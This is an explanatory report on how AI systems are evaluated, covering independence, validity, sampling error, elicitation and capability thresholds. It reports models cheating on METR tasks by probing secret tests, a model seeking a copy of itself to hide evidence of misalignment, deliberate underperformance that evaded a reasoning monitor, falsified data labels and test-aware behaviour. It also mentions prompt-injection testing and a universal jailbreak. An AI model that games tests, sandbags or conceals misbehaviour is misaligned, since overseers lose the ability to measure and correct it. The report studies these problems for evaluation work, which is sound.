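# Internal and external evaluation of AI systems: validity, independence and reproducibility

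## Who evaluates AI systems and what an evaluation claims

An evaluation of an AI system is one or more tests of what the system can do or how it tends to behave. The simplest kind is a benchmark, in which testers ask the system a fixed list of questions and count the correct answers. In other kinds, testers give the system a task to do on a computer and record its actions, or write prompts meant to get past its safeguards. Companies rely on the results to decide whether to release a system and which protections to add. Regulators, customers and researchers use the same results to judge whether those decisions were sound.

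In an internal evaluation, the developer tests its own AI system, while in an external evaluation another organisation tests it. Developers know their systems best and have the strongest interest in a good result. Outside evaluators usually have less at stake and less access to the system.

### One model from first tests to release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, but testing began before most of its own employees could use the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company made internal use conditional on an alignment evaluation, a test for behaviour that goes beyond what the developer and users have authorised.

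OpenAI's staff also ran most of the remaining tests and reported them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. This one covers harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health advice, factual errors, deception and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI uses the dangerous-capability results to decide formally whether a model has reached the capability thresholds in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. These thresholds are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding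 each step. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

Some of the material for these internal tests came from outside organisations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 322 virology questions. Gryphon Scientific helped to write 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks, and 19 scientists with doctorates took another test to provide a human baseline. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* separates writing a test from running it, though the boundary can blur, and lists four options for who writes it: a government, a contractor hired by a government, a third party funded by a grant, or the AI company. The test that used SecureBio's questions was still an internal evaluation because OpenAI ran and marked it.

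Outside organisations also tested Astra directly before release. Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises and measured how well people could follow its reasoning. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, had three days to test the model.

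The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access to the model at first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Once paying users have access, academics can test the model without an invitation, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. OpenAI has also revised its own results. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because staff had misconfigured the test.

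Few organizations specialize in evaluating AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names four private ones, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They mostly test what models can do, and much less often examine how AI companies run themselves.

Outside evaluators can also do two different jobs. Buck, of the non-profit Redwood Research, who writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and UK AISI generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on sabotage by its models. A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Buck expects third parties to produce only a small part of the relevant facts during the riskiest period.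 If that is right, much outside work will consist of checking conclusions that rest on the developer's own measurements.

### First, second and third party

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a spectrum of independence. First-party evaluation is done in-house. In second-party evaluation the developer contracts an outside organisation, and in third-party evaluation the outside organisation works without such a contract. Usage varies, and OpenAI calls its contracted testers "third party assessors", so a reader of a system card has to check what arrangement the testers had with the developer.

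External evaluations are often independent of the company in some respects but not others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside teams that apply their own methods to an early version of a model, reviewers who comment on OpenAI's methods, and subject experts who try the model on tasks from their own field. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings. All of them sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. A tester who declines payment and chooses the method still needs permission to publish, so neither "second-party" nor "third-party" describes the role very well.

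An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for a period with access to staff and internal data, is even harder to classify as internal or external. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Most external testers could not have examined that system, because they reach a model only through an API, the interface by which outside software sends it requests. An embedded evaluator may be independent in employment and conclusions but still depend on the developer for nearly all the evidence. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer to investigate a security incident,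 they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it is free from the developer's influence over its funding, methods, conclusions and publication. Few outside evaluators are fully independent in all four respects. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that external evaluations typically happen when the company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them.

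### Validity, reproducibility and independence

Validity and reproducibility matter as much as independence, though independence is easily mistaken for overall quality. Validity is the degree to which a result supports the claim drawn from it. Reproducibility is whether the same team or another one gets the same result again, given the same materials or a stated method. An evaluation can have any of these three properties without the others, and Astra's system card contains an example of each case.

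Apollo is an outside organisation, but its test may have measured the wrong thing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference may not show a gain in honesty, because at the highest reasoning effort Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its written reasoning in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. The low rate might describe only how the model behaves when its reasoning mentions a test. Apollo itself concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

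HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers for clinicians, shows how a repeatable test can be biased. Anyone who reruns it should get a similar score, but the scoring can reward long answers because they have more chances to meet a marking criterion. OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its score drops from 68.2 to 64.7. A team that skipped the correction could reproduce the 68.2 exactly, but that score would still include the bias.

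OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote the 60 laboratory questions in-house and never published them, which helps validity by keeping the answers out of training data. The test may be sound, but outsiders cannot rerun it or check the scores. Whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold depends on the marking rule. It scored 63.33%, or 90% once OpenAI counted refusals and evasive safe answers as correct, a difference equivalent to sixteen questions.

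### From a score to a claim

A score describes a model running in a particular harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools, limits its time and text, and scores its output. Changes to the harness can change a result substantially, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

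Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out the best a model can do. Better elicitation can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed, which is why OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound. One genuine success is enough in principle to establish that a model can do something. A rule-out claim, that a model lacks a capability, is much harder to support because it rests on failures, and each failure might come from clumsy prompting, too little time, a refusal or the model holding back. When OpenAI's staff told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The experiment shows that a model can be more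 capable than its score suggests even when its recorded reasoning looks innocent, but it gives no evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to.

OpenAI nonetheless has to make rule-out claims, because its policy requires it to determine whether a model is below each threshold. For the Critical level in biology, it used four tests of biological design and prediction. Astra did not pass the threshold on any of them, and the company concluded that it did not have to treat the model as Critical.

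Even with a perfect harness and full effort, a score carries sampling error, because a test contains only some of the questions it might have contained. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of the score is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool. About 95% of the time, the two scores are within 1.96 standard errors of each other.

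In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to find what had gone wrong in 108 laboratory protocols. The threshold was 54%, the 80th-percentile score among the 19 scientists, and Astra scored 45.37% with refusals counted as correct. The standard error is √(0.4537 × 0.5463 / 108), or about 0.048, which gives a 95% range from roughly 36% to 55%. This range just includes the threshold, so on that scoring the result does not clearly separate the model from the experts. The test was the only one of four for the High level in biology on which Astra scored below the threshold. The result did not affect Astra's classification, since OpenAI treated it as High anyway, but a rule-out claim could easily be based on a test of this size.

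Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The standard error is about 2.8 points for Astra's raw score of 55.78% on the 322 virology questions and about 6.2 points for its raw score on the 60 laboratory questions. The formula wrongly gives an error of zero when the observed rate is zero, so statisticians then use the rule of thumb that after *n* trials with no event, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Apollo saw no false labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, which puts the rate below about 0.015% for that one scenario. These calculations do not account for a biased scoring rule, a badly chosen task or error in the human baseline.

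### How much evaluation is internal

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. External evaluation was limited, and the same few evaluators recurred across developers, in some cases with funding from the developers they helped to evaluate. Because these figures count citations, they give a three-day test the same weight as a three-month one and exclude external work that appears after the system card.

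*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 published benchmark results on 5,816 models, many of them from leaderboards. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. But 98.2% of all model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Together, the two counts suggest that outsiders produce plenty of scores, while the evidence that accompanies a release is mainly the developer's own.

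The amount of detail reported about a test also varies with who runs it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 developers' release reports and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them entirely third-party. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. Annotators scored the reporting as 0 (nothing), 1 (a vague mention), 2 (concrete results with little method) or 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models.

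First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The gap held for all seven subjects in a statistical model that accounted for differences between providers and regions. Among large developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs declined over time, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that such things are too difficult to measure. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

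The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is good evidence that developers disclose little about social impact when they release a model, but weak evidence about whose tests are better. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a source reported an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. Their selection also favoured outside work, because they searched for third-party papers that evaluated the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but included developers' reports regardless of content. They left out joint reports with bodies such as METR and UK AISI, which covered subjects outside the seven.

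External evaluation cannot fill every gap either. A university team can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power the training took or whom it paid to label the data. Just 8.06% of the first-party reports mentioned the labelling work, and third parties had published almost nothing on it.

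## What a developer's own tests can establish

A developer that tests a model for safety usually wants to conclude that releasing it will not cause serious harm. A test score supports that conclusion only if the developer makes several further inferences. Suppose a model is given a set of failed laboratory experiments and correctly explains most of the failures. The developer still has to judge whether the model can diagnose failures outside the test, whether that ability would help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

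### From a task result to an acceptable risk

To infer a capability from a result, testers need evidence that the model did the task as intended. A model may pass by finding the answers in a hidden file or reproducing them from its training data, and it may fail because a tool did not work. Testers therefore must read records of what the model did. They also need tasks that use the ability in question, and enough of them to keep the sampling error small.

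Whether a capability would cause harm depends on the people who might use it. A model that can correct laboratory protocols adds little danger if would-be attackers mostly fail because they cannot get the materials. Developers can measure a model's help directly with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do with and without the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes such trials on acquiring biological weapons, and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the models.

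Benchmarks can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. METR, an outside evaluator, expresses ability as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in a human expert's time, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated horizons at 80% reliability from benchmark scores and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from how Naam converted scores on a general index into task lengths.

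The expected harm from misuse of a model depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would get past its safeguards, how much it would raise their chance of success, and how much damage a success would do. A capability test helps estimate only how much the model would raise the chance of success. Developers need separate tests for the safeguards and for security against theft of the model. No test can determine how much risk is acceptable, but a developer can at least set that level in a safety policy before the results come in.

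A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards are strong enough even if it has one. Until about the middle of 2025, companies relied heavily on the first argument, which requires them to claim that their tests rule the capability out.

### Ruling out a capability

Because failures show only that one setup did not bring the ability out, even a long run of them leaves room for doubt. Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

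*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a test of 100 attempts produces no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success. This is the source of the rule of thumb that the upper bound after *n* attempts with no successes is about 3/*n*.

The bound applies only to the setup that the testers used. If better tools would multiply the success rate by five, the bound for a user with those tools is about 15%, and the 100 failures don't show whether such tools exist. Someone who can try ten times and recognise a success has up to a 26% chance of succeeding at least once at the 3% rate, and about an 80% chance at the 15% rate. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a missing file makes the task impossible, all 100 attempts fail for the same reason and the testers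 learn nothing about the model.

Changes in a test's setup can have large effects on the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as an interaction gets longer. In another set of exercises, UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. When performance is still rising, OpenAI advises evaluators to report the score as performance under that budget, not as the limit of the model's ability.

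The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and one in fifty succeeds, a success costs $2,500 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 2% success rate might look reassuring in a table of results.

Developers can make a stronger case that a model lacks a dangerous ability by testing it on something easier than the dangerous task. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about companies' safety practices, quotes an example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Anthropic argued that a model would probably need to succeed consistently at certain hacking puzzles before it could help much with real cyberattacks. If that is right, failure on the puzzles is evidence against the more dangerous ability. The argument still requires good elicitation, and it no longer applies once a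 model solves the puzzles.

### What insiders can test

Developers are well placed to find a hidden ability. They can test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, before anyone outside has access. They can also run a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, which helps because refusals can lower a score without lowering the ability behind it, as with Astra's laboratory questions. A developer can search the training data to find out whether a model has seen a test before. An outsider usually has to look for indirect signs, such as whether the model can recite details of a task before attempting it.

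An outside evaluator lacks much of what a developer has unless the developer shares it. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). OpenAI told METR about incidents it had found by monitoring the model's use inside the company. Developers also usually have far more time than the three days Apollo had with Astra.

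These advantages make an internal finding of danger fairly credible. A company that reports a dangerous capability may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a release, so it has little reason to invent one, although it may profit from a reputation for powerful models. A finding of no danger deserves less trust, because the company may not have used these advantages in its tests.

### The 2025 case against company reports

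In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support the companies' conclusions about safety. The companies rarely explained why their results implied safety, and in several cases they had probably underestimated their models.

In its report on o3, OpenAI did not explain how its test results supported its conclusion about biological risk. It concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point, and it cited four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one test that OpenAI described it as nearing saturation, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think that o3 was still not dangerous, such as that written tests do not measure practical skills, but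 it did not publish them. It also did not state what result would have changed its conclusion.

The other companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human baseline. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Anthropic suspected that Opus 4 had dangerous capabilities. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had declared one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it placed its models below the threshold on that test without mentioning the earlier warning.

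Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also Stein-Perlman's main example of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for this model and 0.21 for its predecessor, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same tasks, 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score. That gap is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap may come from differences in scoring. But without an explanation, a reader cannot tell how far Anthropic's figure understates the model's ability.

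The number of attempts a model gets can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if one attempt in ten succeeded, reasoning that a developer could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. It later gave models a single attempt on AI research tasks.

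Meta's tests of hacking ability had the largest error. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests could not support that conclusion.

The objection that explanations are missing is hard to rebut, because anyone can check the reports for the reasoning. The evidence on elicitation is weaker. Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that large errors occurred at several companies, but not how far the typical score fell short.

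### What later system cards changed

The biggest change is that developers now often assume a model is dangerous when they cannot show otherwise. Anthropic had already done this in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons and released it with stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI did much the same when it treated Astra as High in biology despite mixed results. If the assumption is wrong, the company has added safeguards it did not need, which is usually a much smaller mistake than leaving out safeguards it did need.

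This approach depends more on the safeguards and less on the capability score. It works only where adequate safeguards exist, and companies still claim to rule out more extreme abilities. OpenAI's recent reasoning for such claims is easier to follow than its reasoning for o3. The Astra system card gives a threshold for each test at the Critical level in biology, so readers can see how OpenAI reached its conclusion even if they dispute the tests or the thresholds.

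Anthropic moved further away from single thresholds in February 2026 by adopting a new version of its safety policy. According to *Section 2* of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk, which Anthropic now assesses in regular risk reports. According to the summary's *Overview*, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. It applied safeguards and restricted access to vetted partners. An overall assessment can take in more evidence than a threshold, but it leaves more to the developer's judgement.

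Another kind of argument compares a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. This is a good argument if Anthropic assessed the stronger model properly and releases both on similar terms. If Anthropic releases the weaker model more widely, that model could pose more risk, because far more people can misuse a model on general release than one available only to vetted partners.

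Developers have also revised their threshold definitions. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's August 2026 report defines its thresholds in more detail. The threshold for novel biological weapons now covers only models that substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it neglects other routes to a weapon. He also expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A narrower definition is easier to test, but it also makes a model more likely to fall below the threshold.

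### When the model cheats

External evaluators have to make the same inferences as developers, and their tests can fail in the same ways. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the best-documented example.

METR gives a model a range of software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the curve for a task that takes a person time *t* is

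*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The longest tasks greatly affect *h* for a strong model, because it completes nearly all the short ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same type of harness. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for marking. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, with very different results:

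| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

None of these rules is clearly right. The standard rule may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting the shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks, and the resulting interval extends past five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Cheating also affected METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, though less severely. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6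 after human reviewers found the cheating and METR corrected for it.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking depends entirely on the standard rule.

Although its main test failed, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on the developer's own measurements, even though METR is an outside evaluator.

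The cheating itself is better established, because internal and external evidence agree. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card. In separate coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate METR measured may not apply elsewhere.

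METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. Because OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, had monitored its use inside the company, and had shared the incidents it found, METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice more serious problems, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour can still miss careful misbehaviour. In some incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR acknowledged the difficulty and said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release could not establish whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

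### When the test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. Mythos Preview, for example, solved every task in the hacking benchmark Cybench, so a stronger model could not score any higher. Saturation is a particular problem for rule-out claims, which depend on a model failing at something. After its models had passed most of its autonomy tests, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members for evidence about Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

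Time horizons become unreliable even before a model passes every task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra says that the test has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. Because the model failed so few tasks, curves with very different horizons fit the results almost equally well.

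Small choices in the analysis then matter more. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut the time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and questioned the shape of the curve relating task length to difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but for longer tasks difficulty rose steadily with length. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

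The overall trend in time horizons is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took account of uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons rose by 28–47% when the calculation included failed human attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for safety decisions, because a claim that a model is below some threshold depends on that model's horizon rather than on the trend.

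Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR responded by adding tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks leave models more room to fail, but no program can mark them, so the result depends on who judges them.

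### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging) or behave unusually well on a test of conduct. In both cases it would look safer than it is.

Testers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes an evaluation, but this can mislead them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by UK AISI of two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Testers who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations less often than Opus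 4.5.

Models do not always respond to a suspected test in the same way. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots in hazardous situations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models, which anyone can download, showed a difference in the same direction. If suspicion causes the safer behaviour, simulated tests underestimate how often robots will act dangerously in real use. But an obvious hazard might also make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response, guessed that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

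Apollo looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 by creating situations in which a high score might lead developers to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly. In 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in versions without the incentive to underperform. The model may not tend to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it realised what Apollo was looking for.

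### What a valid test of an agent needs

In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators to start with the claim they want to support, because different claims need different setups. To measure the most a model can do, they should use the best tools, harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. METR uses a small set of standard harnesses for this purpose, which makes its time horizons comparable, but they can understate what a model would achieve with a harness built for the job.

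A test of safeguards should match the attacker the developer is worried about. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards for many harmful requests. They then built a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long interactions. Testing only simple prompts would have provided little evidence of how well the safeguards resist an expert.

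Whatever the claim, OpenAI wants evaluators to examine samples of the model's behaviour in every test. They should look for cheating, refusals, sandbagging, answers the model had already seen, and impossible or wrongly marked tasks. Their report should give the model's settings, tools and safeguards, the number of attempts, and the time and money spent, and should explain how any problems affected the score. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this is useful, because a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not know how much it depended on how METR treated cheating.

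OpenAI wrote the advice for outside evaluators, but readers need the same information to judge a developer's own tests, and a fixed reporting checklist could require both developers and outside evaluators to provide it. The playbook does not settle how to test for misalignment, which concerns how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. A harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves, so the setup that best reveals an ability may not be the right one for measuring behavior.

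## Staff surveys as evidence about a model

Anthropic came to rely on the opinions of its staff once its models had passed most of its autonomy tests. Staff use a new model before its release, on research work that can take weeks, so they may notice weaknesses that a benchmark would miss. But they are few and work for the company whose model they are judging.

### How the survey became the main evidence

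Anthropic's surveys concern a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. One of Anthropic's worries is that automated research could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk no longer work.

Anthropic introduced the survey in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its automated tests were still sufficient at that point, and the survey was a small addition to them. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on one set of small research tasks, and Anthropic had decided in advance that any score below 0.6 would rule out the capability. For the survey, a few members of technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. None of the four who answered thought it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic reasoned that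 building a representative set of research tasks might be more expensive and less informative than measuring a model's effects inside the company.

Anthropic had also decided in advance to treat the capability as ruled out if fewer than half of the participants said yes and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. It ran further surveys for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The November survey had 18 participants, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, although two called it, with caveats, a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

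The rule was very lenient, because Anthropic could still have ruled the capability out if eight of those 18 people had said yes. If eight experienced users think a model can do a junior colleague's job, there is a substantial chance they are right.

By November the automated tests had nearly stopped being useful, since Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the tasks with the 0.6 limit. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.612. In another test, it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and described the case for ruling out the capability as more tenuous than for any earlier model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, criticised the company for going ahead based on a staff survey, but thought that every other developer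 had a worse system.

The decision had little effect on the safeguards for Opus 4.6. A model that crosses the threshold needs ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already applied, and a written argument that the company has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic chose to write a report on those risks anyway, because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The survey mattered more in the company's February 2026 risk report, where it was the main support for Anthropic's much broader claim that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

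### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. This time it deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Anthropic set no rule in advance, but said it would expect many yes answers, across most kinds of work, if a model had crossed the threshold.

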